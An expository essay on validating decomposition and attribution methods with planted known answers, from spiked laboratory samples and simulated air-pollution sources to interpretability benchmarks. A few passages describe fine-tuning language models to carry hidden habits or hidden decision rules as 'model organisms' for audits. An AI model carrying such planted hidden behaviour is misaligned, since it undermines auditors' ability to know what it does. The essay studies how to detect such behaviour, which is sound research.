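# Testing decomposition and attribution methods with planted known answers

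## Decomposition, attribution and the planted known answer

Many sciences measure mixtures. A blood sample contains several types of cell, and an air filter in a city collects particles from traffic, cooking and wood fires. A decomposition method expresses each such observation as a combination of underlying components. An attribution method assigns credit for a model's output to input features, internal parts of the model or training examples. On real data, the correct answer is usually unknown, so researchers have little to check either kind of method against. They can instead test the method on planted cases, where they put in a sample, feature, rule or behaviour themselves and so know the correct answer (the ground truth) before the method runs. Chemists and clinical laboratories routinely use such tests, and researchers who interpret neural networks use them too.

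### The mixture equation

Most decomposition methods start from a weighted sum:

x = Σ sₖpₖ + noise

The observation x is a list of measured numbers. The profile pₖ is the list that a pure sample of component k would give, and sₖ is the share of that component in the mixture. Shares cannot be negative, and they add up to one when the components make up the whole sample. In *Discovering reference-missing cell types in bulk transcriptomics* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), x is the activity of thousands of genes in a piece of tissue, and each profile belongs to one type of cell. In remote sensing, x is the light that one pixel records at many wavelengths, and the profiles are the spectra of pure materials on the ground.

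Suppose two components have three measurements each, A = (10, 0, 2) and B = (0, 10, 2). A mixture of 70% A and 30% B gives (7, 3, 2). Least squares chooses the shares that minimize the sum of squared differences between the observation and its reconstruction, and here it returns exactly 70% and 30%. These are ideal conditions for the method, because there is no noise and the analyst has the right profiles for A and B.

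Often the analyst has no profiles and must find them together with the shares. Non-negative matrix factorisation does this by stacking the observations in a matrix X and searching for two matrices without negative entries, profiles W and shares H, such that X ≈ WHᵀ. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on photographs of faces, where the components correspond to noses, ears and eyes, and on collections of documents, where they correspond to topics. Air-quality researchers use a closely related method, positive matrix factorisation, to split particle measurements into pollution sources. Sparse autoencoders similarly express a neural network's activations as weighted sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

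### Attribution

Attribution starts from a model f that turns an input into an output. A common way to measure the importance of one component of the input is to remove it and see how far the output moves. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write this as

eⱼ = f(x) − f(x without Sⱼ)

where Sⱼ may be a single number in a table, a patch of an image or a stretch of a time series. The same subtraction works on internal parts, if the researcher switches off a unit or a connection and leaves the input alone. For training data the comparison is between the model as it stands and the model that would have resulted without a given example. Retraining a large model for every example costs too much, so methods of this last kind mostly estimate the difference.

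Removing one component at a time is known to miss redundant causes. If an alarm rings when either of two sensors fires, and both fire, removing either sensor alone doesn't stop the alarm. Both sensors therefore score zero, although together they explain the whole output. A tester who plants a cause has to define "importance" before judging whether an attribution is right or wrong.

### Why a good fit does not show that the parts are right

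The natural way to check a decomposition is to add the parts back together and compare the sum with the data. A mismatch is a reason to reject the decomposition, but a good match is much weaker evidence than it looks, because quite different parts can have the same sum.

Suppose the analyst has many noise-free mixtures of A and B but not their profiles, and every mixture contains between 20% and 80% A. The profiles A′ = (8, 2, 2) and B′ = (2, 8, 2) reproduce all of these mixtures exactly, with no negative numbers. The 70/30 sample becomes 83% A′ and 17% B′, which fits as well as the original description, although at most one of the two is true.

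Fu and colleagues give the general form. For any invertible matrix Q,

X = WHᵀ = (WQ)(HQ⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

so one can blend the profiles with Q, undo the blending in the shares, and leave the product as it was. Constraints shrink the set of possible Qs. A single sample of pure A would rule out the false profiles above, since it would need 133% of A′ and minus 33% of B′. But the requirement that nothing be negative does not always leave one answer, as *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) sets out. Some of the remaining freedom is harmless: the components may come out in a different order or on a different scale. It only means that a tester has to match each returned component to a planted one before scoring.

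A missing component causes a different kind of error, which arises even when all the profiles in use are correct. Fan and colleagues write the true mixture as the usual sum plus a second sum over cell types for which the analyst has no profile. The method has no term for the second sum, so whatever part of it resembles the known profiles is added to their shares, and the rest ends up in the residual, the difference between the observation and its reconstruction.

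Now plant 50% A, 30% B and 20% of an unmodelled component C = (5, 5, 0). The mixture is (6, 4, 1.6). Least squares with A and B alone comes down to two equations for the shares a and b:

104a + 4b = 63.2
4a + 104b = 43.2

The solution is about 59% A and 39% B, each 9 points too high. C looks like half of A plus half of B with the third measurement removed, so the fit splits its 20% evenly between them. The reconstruction is (5.93, 3.93, 1.97). The residual, (0.07, 0.07, −0.37), has a length of 0.38, about 5% of the observation's 7.39. An analyst whose instrument has errors of a few per cent would see nothing wrong. Forcing the two shares to add up to one makes the error slightly larger, giving 60% A and 40% B. With only this one sample, the analyst can detect the error only by comparing the solution with the planted answer.

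Residuals from many samples can contain evidence of C, because the residual from C points in the same direction every time and grows with the amount of C, whereas noise would scatter. Ivich, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern in *Missing cell types in single-cell references impact deconvolution of bulk data*. They built mixtures of cells with known shares, deleted some types from the reference profiles, ran the decomposition and then factorised the residuals. The factors often tracked the true shares of the deleted types, though less clearly when those types resembled others or when the data were noisy. The planted shares were still needed to establish what the pattern in the residuals was.

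A method can give stable answers when rerun on slightly different data and still be wrong. Hemann, Brinkman and colleagues (2009) showed this with simulated air pollution data in *Assessing positive matrix factorization model fit*. They refitted the model to many resampled copies of the data and compared the results with the sources they had put in. Some estimates of a source's contribution barely varied between copies but were badly biased.

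Attribution has a similar problem when two input features always take the same value in the available data. An explanation that credits one feature will predict the model's outputs as well as an explanation that credits the other, though the model may use only one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise object that explanations with similar fidelity scores, which measure how well an explanation reproduces a model's output, can give inconsistent accounts of what the model does. To tell which feature the model uses, researchers have to change one while holding the other constant, or build a model in which the answer is fixed in advance.

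### How to plant a case

The tester first chooses the answer, in a form that the method could return. For a decomposition, this is a list of shares, perhaps with the profiles. For an attribution, it is a score for each feature or the set of parts responsible. With a trained model, the features that generated the correct labels may differ from the features the model relies on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat these as two separate notions of ground truth and test explanations against what the model relies on.

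The next step is to build the test case. For pancreas and blood, Avila Cobos, Alquicira-Hernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking of cell type deconvolution pipelines for transcriptomics data*, chose at random how many cell types each mixture would contain, from two to five, and which ones, then gave each type a share in steps of 5%. They picked real cells at random to match those shares, at least 100 per mixture, and added up their gene counts. They made a thousand mixtures from one half of each dataset and took the cells for the reference profiles from the other half, so that no cell was used in both.

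Then the tester inserts the planted part into its surroundings. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), which covers laboratory tests on medicines, calls this a spiking study. The laboratory prepares a normal sample without the substance of interest, then adds a known amount of it. If the laboratory cannot reproduce the surroundings, it adds the substance to a real sample and measures both the spiked and unspiked versions. Chein-I Chang's *Hyperspectral Data Processing* (2013) describes two ways to insert a known material into satellite-type images. The tester can replace background pixels with pixels of the material, or superimpose the background on those pixels. Replacement leaves clean examples of the material for a method to find. Superimposing leaves no pure pixel anywhere, and the book describes this as more realistic.

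After that, the method runs exactly as it would on real data. The European Medicines Agency asks for regular test conditions, including the usual surroundings and preparation steps. Horowitz and Alter (2014), in advice to clinical laboratories on a blood test for heart damage, tell staff to analyse and report samples sent for external quality checks just as they would genuine ones. The person who runs the method should also not know the answer. This matters for decomposition because many methods leave decisions to the user. In positive matrix factorisation, for example, the user sets the number of components. A user who knows that nine pollution sources went into the data will be inclined to choose nine components, but won't have that help with real air.

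Finally, the tester scores the result and repeats the test with other amounts, including none. Testing a single amount can mislead, because a method that works at 30% may fail at 1%. For accuracy, the European Medicines Agency gives the example of three concentrations with three replicates each. A blank, which is a case with nothing planted, is just as necessary, because without one a method that reports the component in every sample would get full marks for detection.

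### How to score the result

Here, s is the planted share and ŝ is the share that the method returns. Bias is the average of ŝ − s over the planted cases, so it is near zero when overestimates and underestimates are similar in size and frequency. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average of (ŝ − s)², which counts misses in either direction and gives large ones extra weight. Its square equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, so a large bias can produce a large error even when the errors vary little, as Hemann and colleagues found. Recovery is the amount found as a percentage of the amount planted; for a spiked real sample, the analyst first subtracts the amount found in the unspiked version.

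For the mixture with the unmodelled component the scores are:

| Component | Planted | Returned | Error (points) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 59.3% | +9.3 | 119% |
| B | 30% | 39.3% | +9.3 | 131% |
| C | 20% | none | −20.0 | 0% |

The root-mean-square error is 9.3 points over A and B, and 13.8 points if C counts as a zero. Testers should state which figure they report, because the difference is large and readers can't guess which one it is.

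Many publications report the correlation between planted and returned shares, which can hide this sort of error. If C stayed at 20% while the share of A varied from sample to sample, every estimate for A would be 9.3 points too high, yet the correlation would be 1. Avila Cobos and colleagues warn that correlation can be high even when errors are large, and they also report the root-mean-square error. Fan and colleagues instead use the concordance correlation coefficient, which drops when estimates are shifted or stretched relative to the truth. If the true shares of A had a standard deviation of 10 points, the concordance coefficient would be 0.70 in this example.

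The false-positive rate is the fraction of blanks in which the method reports a component that nobody planted. Methods rarely return exactly zero on a blank, and because most decompositions forbid negative shares, any error there is an overestimate. A small positive share therefore means little until one knows how large the shares get on blanks.

The limit of detection is the smallest planted amount that a method reliably tells apart from a blank. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain how clinical laboratories calculate it, in two stages:

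limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of low-amount samples

If the readings follow a bell curve, 5% of blanks exceed the limit of blank and count as false positives. Of the samples that contain the substance at the limit of detection, 5% fall below the limit of blank, and the method misses them. If blanks return 0.5% on average with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and samples with a small planted amount have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the limit of blank is 1.16% and the limit of detection is about 2%.

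An older shortcut uses only blanks and sets the limit two or more standard deviations above their mean. Armbruster and Pry object that this gives no evidence that a small real amount would produce a reading above the limit, and they quote an earlier verdict that such a limit "defines only the ability to measure nothing". So the tester also has to plant small amounts, and enough of them. Armbruster and Pry recommend 60 replicates for a manufacturer that establishes the limits and 20 for a laboratory that verifies them.

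Attribution methods often return a ranking or a yes-or-no verdict. For these, the tester counts how many planted causes the method found and how many features it wrongly flagged. The tester can vary properties such as the strength of the planted cause or how often it operates.

### Kinds of planted case

Fully synthetic data come from equations. Hemann and colleagues simulated a year of daily air samples from nine sources, with 39 chemical species in each sample. They took the chemical profiles from published measurements, gave the sources daily, weekly or seasonal patterns, scaled the totals to real levels in Denver and added measurement error. The tester knows every source's share and profile and can change any of them. But the data contain only the complications that the tester builds in. The simulation left out some particle sources found in real air, and Hemann and colleagues note that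 these could make the method harder to apply to real air samples.

Numerical mixtures of real samples, such as the pancreas and blood mixtures described above, are more realistic. They are a form of semi-synthetic data, in which the cells are real, with all their natural variation, and only the proportions are artificial. But a computer makes the mixtures by adding up gene counts, so they obey the mixture equation by construction. A test of this kind therefore cannot show whether real tissue, measured by a real instrument, obeys it too.

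Physical mixtures test that assumption. *Detection of Human Microchimerism following Allogeneic Cell Transplantation Using Droplet Digital PCR*, a study of how to find traces of donor cells in transplant patients, diluted donor DNA fourfold repeatedly, from 100% down to 0.0061%, and included a 0% blank. It ran eight replicates of each dilution on three identical plates. *Evaluation of iodine detection and quantification limits in photon-counting CT* used a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient's body, with tubes of iodine solution and one tube without iodine. Physical mixtures pass through the same machine as real samples or patients, so the data include the machine's errors. They take more work to make, and they can contain only components that someone can isolate and measure out.

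Developers can also plant a known answer in a neural network through training. They can train an image classifier on pictures in which a chosen mark always goes with one label, or fine-tune a language model until it shows a particular hidden habit. Researchers call a language model of this kind a model organism. Training gives a developer less control than a chemist has when adding a measured amount of a substance to a flask, because the developer knows only what the training examples rewarded. The tester still has to measure whether the network learned the intended rule, how often it acts on that rule, and which internal parts carry it out.

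## Three views of what a planted test can show

A researcher who plants an answer in a neural network learns how a method performs on that network, but usually wants to know how it performs on ordinary models, where nobody knows the answer. Some researchers treat the score on the planted network as calibration, an estimate of the method's error on ordinary models. Others treat it as screening, which can rule a method out but can't show that it works on ordinary models. A third group thinks the decisive test uses behaviour that nobody planted, and that a method passes if its users can predict what happens when they intervene on the model. Many researchers combine these views.

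### Planting as calibration

Without known answers, people tend to judge an interpretation by whether it looks sensible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between an interpretation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An interpretation can have either without the other. Researchers who select methods by plausibility will therefore favour methods that return what people already expect, and they cannot tell how often those methods are wrong.

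Planted cases give testers an error rate, which they can use to compare methods and to check whether a change improves a method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add a practical reason to use synthetic cases. Removing a feature from real data to measure its effect can introduce artefacts. For example, a photograph with a grey square over a dog's ear is unlike the photographs the model learned from, so the model may be reacting to the square rather than to the missing ear. In a synthetic setting, the tester can make the altered input as normal as the original.

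The scores that researchers use on ordinary models also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the measures used to rank sparse autoencoders and notes that an autoencoder's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models. Its test bed generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. Researchers can train autoencoders on these activations, measure how well each dictionary matches the known directions, and check whether a benchmark's score rises and falls with the match. If it doesn't, a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that an autoencoder works well on a real language model.

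Advocates of calibration can admit that a method's error on planted cases will differ from its error on real ones. They argue that the error on planted cases is the best estimate available, and that the estimate should improve as those cases become more realistic. Chemists reason the same way about spiked samples, but adding a substance to blood leaves most of the blood unchanged. Training a behaviour into a network changes weights that the network also uses for other things, so the planted behaviour and its surroundings change together.

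### Planting as screening

A method that fails on an easy case will probably fail on a hard one, but a method that succeeds on the easy case may still fail on the hard one. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning in *Pando* to their benchmark, a collection of small language models with hidden decision rules planted by fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they gave up some realism for control and that success on the benchmark "does not guarantee success on harder tasks and setups". Most of the tools that read the models' internals added little to what an investigator could infer from the models' answers alone, and Zhong and colleagues take this as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. The benchmark is therefore mainly a sanity check, and its negative results are stronger evidence than its positive ones.

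Some screening tests don't need a planted answer. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some explanation methods gave the same output as before. Such an explanation can't depend on what the network learned. The test works like a blank in chemistry because it removes what the method claims to detect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) turns this into a reporting rule: a method largely insensitive to a model's parameters should not, by itself, support strong claims about how that model reasons. Passing the test shows only that a method's output depends on the weights in some way.

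### Prediction as the decisive test

An explanation of how a model works implies predictions about conditions nobody has tried yet. Researchers can test those predictions on the model they care about, so they don't have to extrapolate from an artificial model to a natural one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires that the test be able to refute the explanation, and that some counterfactual predictions be compared with the model's behaviour under intervention. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks interpretability to meet standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. It rates four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, and finds that none currently meets all three.

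*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, sets out a protocol for the claim that a set of components S carries out a behaviour B:

- Necessity: disable S and measure how much B suffers, compared with disabling random components of the same number.
- Sufficiency: replace everything outside S with reference activations and measure how much of B remains, again with random sets for comparison.
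- Interchange: swap the activations of S between inputs that call for different behaviours, and see whether the output follows the swap.
- Specificity: measure the effect of the same interventions on other behaviours.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes a further test alongside interventions, in which researchers use a model's internals to predict its outputs on unfamiliar inputs. This differs from predicting the effect of an intervention, because an internal signal may predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Similarly, a barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

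Intervention tests can give wrong verdicts. Testing whether one sensor of the two-sensor alarm is necessary would suggest, incorrectly, that the sensor does nothing. Several accounts may also fit the results of every intervention tried so far. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers state which causal quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which rival accounts they can't distinguish with their evidence. Researchers would again need cases with known answers to measure how often intervention tests are wrong.

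These works do not reject planting known answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tests its proposal on classifiers trained in a synthetic setting. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who argue for synthetic ground truth, use interventions to define it.

### The microprocessor study

The best-known test of analysis methods on a fully understood system comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, although nobody planted anything in it for the test. Jonas and Kording used a simulation to get the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

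Jonas and Kording first did the equivalent of a brain lesion study on the chip. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any one of 186 others stopped exactly one. The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which the games happen to use differently, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

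They then looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a certain stimulus. They found a few that depended on it strongly, but none of the five they display is directly involved in setting the brightness. They also analyzed which regions of the chip influence which others, and got a mixture of true and false connections. In Pitfall, for example, the analysis missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, on the other registers.

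Jonas and Kording also ran non-negative matrix factorisation on the activity of all the transistors at once. They set the number of components to six by hand, because that gave the most interpretable results, and compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, so the method would have done rather well on a test of whether it finds real signals. Jonas and Kording still judged that it gave little insight into how the chip processes information. The result therefore depends on what the tester asks the method to recover.

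One weakness of the study as a test is that its standard, a satisfying understanding of the processor, is a matter of judgement and doesn't measure how far each method missed. Another is that the games use many functions of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say that lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, so the poor results are partly due to the experiment's design. Advocates of prediction could add that running other games would test the claim about Donkey Kong transistors without a circuit diagram. Jonas and Kording expect the claim to fail for those games.

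They warn against generalising from chips to brains, but they don't accept that the differences between the two excuse the methods. Many of the differences make the chip easier to analyse: it has one type of transistor, behaves deterministically, and can be manipulated at any point. They recommend using known systems as "a sieve for ideas", which is the screening view, and as a testbed where a field can measure its progress, which is closer to calibration.

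### Can known-answer networks be a scoreboard?

The microprocessor study came up again on the forum LessWrong, in *Zach Furman's Shortform*. Furman argued that in most areas of machine learning, researchers can use public benchmarks to identify bad ideas quickly, but that research into how networks work internally has nothing comparable. Several methods had become popular through hype, he wrote, and then stalled when later work found that their insights were mostly noise, easy to fake, or valid only in selected settings. He cited the chip as an example of how standard tools can produce plausible but wrong explanations, and concluded that researchers must design their own safeguards.

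*InterpBench* (2024) is a set of small networks trained to follow circuits chosen in advance. One of its developers asked why the field shouldn't require methods to find known answers in model organisms, as the microprocessor study itself recommends. Researchers would then need to make one sufficiently realistic organism rather than cover every source of doubt. The developer thought researchers could still make progress by building on the idea with better execution.

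Furman agreed that this was a good direction, but said it would not work the way capability benchmarks do. If researchers train a model realistically, they don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the algorithm and the training may not be realistic. He didn't think the problem was unsolvable, and he called work with known answers very valuable. He objected to treating a rising score on such a benchmark as a substitute for ordinary scientific care.

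The developer and Furman disagree less than they seem to. The developer's proposal needs only a benchmark good enough for improving methods, while Furman wanted one good enough that researchers could stop worrying about other errors. No current benchmark of planted networks meets that higher standard, and his dilemma explains why it is hard to meet.

Another participant objected that we can already predict what a network does by running it. That is true for any input someone thinks of trying, but an account of the mechanism could still be useful when a behaviour appears only on inputs nobody has thought of.

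### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to check the claim that failures count for more than passes. Call a method sound if it would give correct answers on ordinary models. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 30% of methods are sound, that sound methods pass a planted test 95% of the time, and that unsound methods pass it 50% of the time. Then

P(sound | pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 45%

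P(sound | failure) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 4%

A pass raises confidence from 30% to 45%, so the method is still more likely unsound than sound. A failure nearly settles the matter. This is the pattern that the screening view describes, but it changes with the test:

| Planted test | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Sound, after a pass | Sound, after a failure |
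|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Lenient, with unnatural cases | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |

If only 10% of unsound methods pass, a pass raises confidence to 80%, which is considerable support. Testers can make it harder for unsound methods to pass by adding blanks and misleading clues, or by requiring the method to beat an investigator who sees only the model's answers. They can also use several tests. Two passes on lenient tests would raise confidence to about 61%, provided that unsound methods that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass the other. Two benchmarks with the same flaw would not meet that condition.

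The last row covers planted cases so unnatural that sound methods often fail on them. After a failure, the chance that the method is sound is 26%, only slightly below the 30% before the test. A pass multiplies the odds by 1.2 and a failure divides them by 1.25, so a failure is barely more informative than a pass. A failure is strong evidence only if sound methods nearly always pass. People who distrust good results because planted models are artificial should also ask whether the same artificiality could have caused the bad ones.

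The calculation assumes that a method is either sound or unsound. An advocate of calibration would object that a method may be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another, and that a pass-or-fail verdict omits the size of the error.

### What the disagreement turns on

A planted test can mislead if the planted answer is not the true one. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that credit input features, builds its models by hand because a trained model may not use the features that generated its data, in which case the planted answer may be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 trained networks learned a different rule from the one intended. A perfect method would disagree with the planted answer on those 20 and score 80%, while a method that always guessed the intended rule would score 100%. Checking the networks beforehand reduces this risk, though a network may give the expected outputs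 for an unexpected reason.

The score may also depend on how the rule was planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, took 80 of Pando's models and planted the same rules again with a different kind of training, which did less damage to the models' general abilities. The more a model's abilities improved under the new training, the more the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve at revealing the rule. The logit lens was among the tools that had given no reliable benefit on the original models, and part of that failure may have come from the original training. This evidence is a correlation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't establish that the logit lens would have passed on undamaged models, but it is a concrete reason to take the last row of the table seriously.

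Finally, the views differ over whether a score carries over to natural behaviour. The lower-bound argument of Zhong and colleagues assumes that planted cases are easier than real ones in the respects that matter to the method. That seems likely when the planted rule is short and its inputs are clearly labelled, but less so when the planting has damaged the model. Calibration requires the stronger assumption that errors are of similar size in both settings. Researchers could test both assumptions by using methods with good and bad planted scores to predict the effects of interventions on natural behaviour. If the methods that failed on planted cases predicted these effects as well as those that passed, the planted test would be of little use even for screening.

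## Measuring the error of a decomposition with planted mixtures

A laboratory can weigh the fine particles on an air filter and measure their chemistry, but no instrument can weigh the portion that came from diesel engines or wood fires, so researchers have to calculate it. Similar calculations estimate how much of a lake's mud came from farmland and how much of a tumour sample is healthy tissue. In all three fields, researchers have measured the error in these calculations by making mixtures with known proportions.

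### A year of air with nine known sources

In positive matrix factorisation, the table of measurements Xᵢⱼ holds the concentration of chemical j on day i. The program splits it into Gᵢₖ, the amount that source k contributed on day i, and Fₖⱼ, the fraction that chemical j makes up in the particles from source k. It chooses the values, none of them negative, that minimise

Q = Σᵢⱼ (Eᵢⱼ / Sᵢⱼ)²

where Eᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ − ΣₖGᵢₖFₖⱼ is the residual and Sᵢⱼ is the uncertainty of the measurement. A residual of 0.2 adds 4 to Q if the uncertainty is 0.1, but only 0.25 if the uncertainty is 0.4. Imprecise measurements therefore have little influence on the result.

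Hemann and colleagues tested the method for a Denver health study that would compare each source's daily contribution with daily deaths and hospital admissions, so they wanted to know the error on each day, not only the error in the annual average. The nine sources in their simulated year were ammonium sulphate, ammonium nitrate, petrol vehicles, diesel vehicles, road dust, wood burning, meat cooking, natural gas and plant debris. Some of these rose and fell together, which makes them harder to separate. The correlation between petrol vehicles and meat cooking, for example, was 0.81.

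Hemann and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much the estimates depend on which days are in the data, since a single fit would not show this. They made 1,000 new versions of the year, called replicates, by drawing blocks of four consecutive days at random from the original data. They drew blocks because pollution on one day resembles pollution on the days before, and they joined the end of the year to its beginning so that every day had the same chance of selection. Some days appear several times in a replicate and others not at all, so they recorded which days went into each one. This gave them hundreds of estimates for every source on every day, which they could compare with the planted amount.

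Hemann and colleagues first had to work out which source was which in each solution. The usual method is to match sources whose contributions have similar patterns over time, but resampling scrambles the order of the days, so they matched the chemical profiles instead. They sorted five solutions by eye and used them to train nine small neural networks, each of which recognised the profile of one source. If a profile matched two sources or none, they discarded the whole solution. Matching by time pattern could easily have swapped diesel and road dust in some replicates, and the swaps would have looked like uncertainty in the estimates.

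Even so, the matching failed often when the program looked for nine sources:

| | Eight sources requested | Nine sources requested |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No solution found | 2 | 1 |
| Sources not matched uniquely | 45 | 263 |
| Solutions kept | 953 | 736 |

With eight sources, the program merged meat cooking and natural gas, which made the rest easier to tell apart. The eight- and nine-source solutions fit the original simulated data about equally well and made about as much physical sense, so an analyst without the planted answer would have had little reason to prefer the correct number. The discarded solutions were the ones in which the sources were hardest to separate, so an uncertainty estimate based on the remaining 736 is probably too low.

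The nine sources fell into three groups. The estimates for two sources varied little between replicates and were moderately biased. The estimates for another four, including diesel and road dust, rose and fell on the right days but had a large bias. The estimates for the other three were inaccurate in size and timing, and unstable, and these sources' planted contributions were moderately correlated with one another.

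Resampling cannot reveal this kind of bias. All the replicates come from the same year and go through the same model, so the error occurs in every fit and does not show up as variation between fits.

How much the bias matters depends on how the estimates are used. Suppose the estimate for diesel were always twice the true amount. The health study could still detect that hospital admissions rise on days with more diesel pollution, but it would report half the true effect per microgram. If the estimate instead rose and fell on the wrong days, the study might miss the association or attribute it to another source. Hemann and colleagues warn against applying their results to real pollution in general. They suggest simulating the particular situation a study will face to find out which of its estimates need special care.

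### What the European comparisons measured

Hemann and colleagues used one program with one set of choices. In *A New Methodology to Assess the Performance and Uncertainty of Source Apportionment*, Belis, Karagulian and colleagues (2015) gave the same data to many groups, who chose their own programs and settings. Sixteen organisations analysed real measurements from St Louis, and 21 analysed a synthetic year of data based on Milan, with eight planted sources. Together they submitted 47 results containing 344 estimates of a source's average contribution. Belis and colleagues report that 87% of these estimates met the quality objective, a standard uncertainty of 50%.

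Only the synthetic year had a planted answer. For St Louis, the reference value for each source was an average of the participants' estimates, calculated so that outliers had little influence. If most participants made the same error, the average would contain it, and their estimates would still pass. The same applies to a later exercise with real air from Lens in northern France, which Belis, Pernigotti and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluation of receptor and chemical transport models for PM10 source apportionment*.

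| Data | Results submitted | Reference value | Period averages accepted | Time series accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis, real | 22 | participants' average | 85% | no pass rate given |
| Milan, synthetic | 25 | planted amount | 89% | no pass rate given |
| Lens, real | 38 | participants' average | 91% | 72% |

The 91% and 72% for Lens are therefore rates of agreement between analysts. Only the 89% for the synthetic year measures accuracy.

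The criterion is also lenient. It uses a z-score, which is the distance between an estimate and the reference value, divided by the standard deviation that the organisers consider tolerable, here 50% of the reference value. Comparisons between laboratories conventionally accept z-scores between −2 and 2. With that cut-off, an estimate could lie anywhere between zero and twice the planted amount and still pass. A high pass rate therefore means that the estimates are roughly the right size, not that they are accurate to within a few per cent. That may be enough to decide whether a city should act on traffic or on wood stoves.

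The pass rate also varied between sources. Salt contributed only about 1% of the particle mass in the synthetic year, and more than half of the estimates of its contribution failed, mostly because they were too high. Many participants slightly underestimated ammonium nitrate, the largest source at 29%, but not by enough to fail. More than half of the results had the correct number of sources, and all but one had between six and nine.

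Participants also had to state how uncertain their estimates were, and these uncertainties averaged 13%. Because the answer was planted, Belis and colleagues could check the uncertainties as well as the estimates. They compared the uncertainties with the noise in the synthetic data and judged 68% of them consistent with it and 19% probably too small.

For Lens, the second test compared the day-to-day series. It divided the root-mean-square error by the uncertainty of the reference series and accepted values below 1. This is stricter because errors on individual days can cancel in an average, so a series with the wrong timing can still have the right average. The 72% is therefore more relevant to a study of daily health effects, though it too measures only how well the analysts agreed.

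### How much depends on the analyst

In the synthetic round, Belis and colleagues compared people who had used the same program on the same data. The standard deviation of their mean source estimates was between 1.4 and 1.7 micrograms per cubic metre for each of the three most common programs, and 1.7 across all participants. Belis and colleagues conclude that the analyst's judgement had a limited effect on average, although outliers often came from less experienced users.

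The same figures also suggest that the choice between the common programs made little difference. People who used the same program disagreed about as much as the participants as a whole, so most of the disagreement must come from their settings and judgements. This disagreement is only the spread of the estimates, so we can't use it to determine how much of their distance from the planted amounts is due to the analyst and how much to the algorithm.

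A form of factor analysis that allows negative contributions and ignores measurement uncertainty was the only method with half of its scores outside the acceptable range. Few participants used it, so this is limited evidence. But in one result it returned a negative amount of salt, which is physically impossible whatever the planted answer.

In the Lens exercise, analysts who had done more than ten such studies, about a quarter of the participants, always scored well, and their time series were significantly better than those of less experienced analysts. The difference was smaller for the annual averages. Results with about nine sources, the typical number, also had better averages than results with at least three more or fewer. Belis and colleagues attribute one of the worst scores to a misunderstanding about how to report the averages, not to the decomposition.

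The reference in Lens was the participants' average, so a good score there means being close to the consensus. Experienced analysts may be more accurate, or they may have learned the same conventions. The organisers would have to repeat the comparison with planted sources to separate these explanations.

### Soils mixed in known proportions

Sediment fingerprinting estimates where the mud in a river or lake came from. Researchers measure properties called tracers, such as metal content and colour, in soils from possible sources like forest, cropland and river banks. They then calculate which combination of these soils would produce the tracer values found in the sediment.

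In *Sensitivity of fluvial sediment source apportionment to mixing model assumptions*, Cooper, Krueger and colleagues (2014) applied 13 versions of a mixing model to the same data from the River Blackwater in Norfolk, England. They found that different assumptions about error and model structure could change the estimated contributions of the sediment sources. Because the true contributions in a real river are unknown, the comparison could not show which version was closest to the truth.

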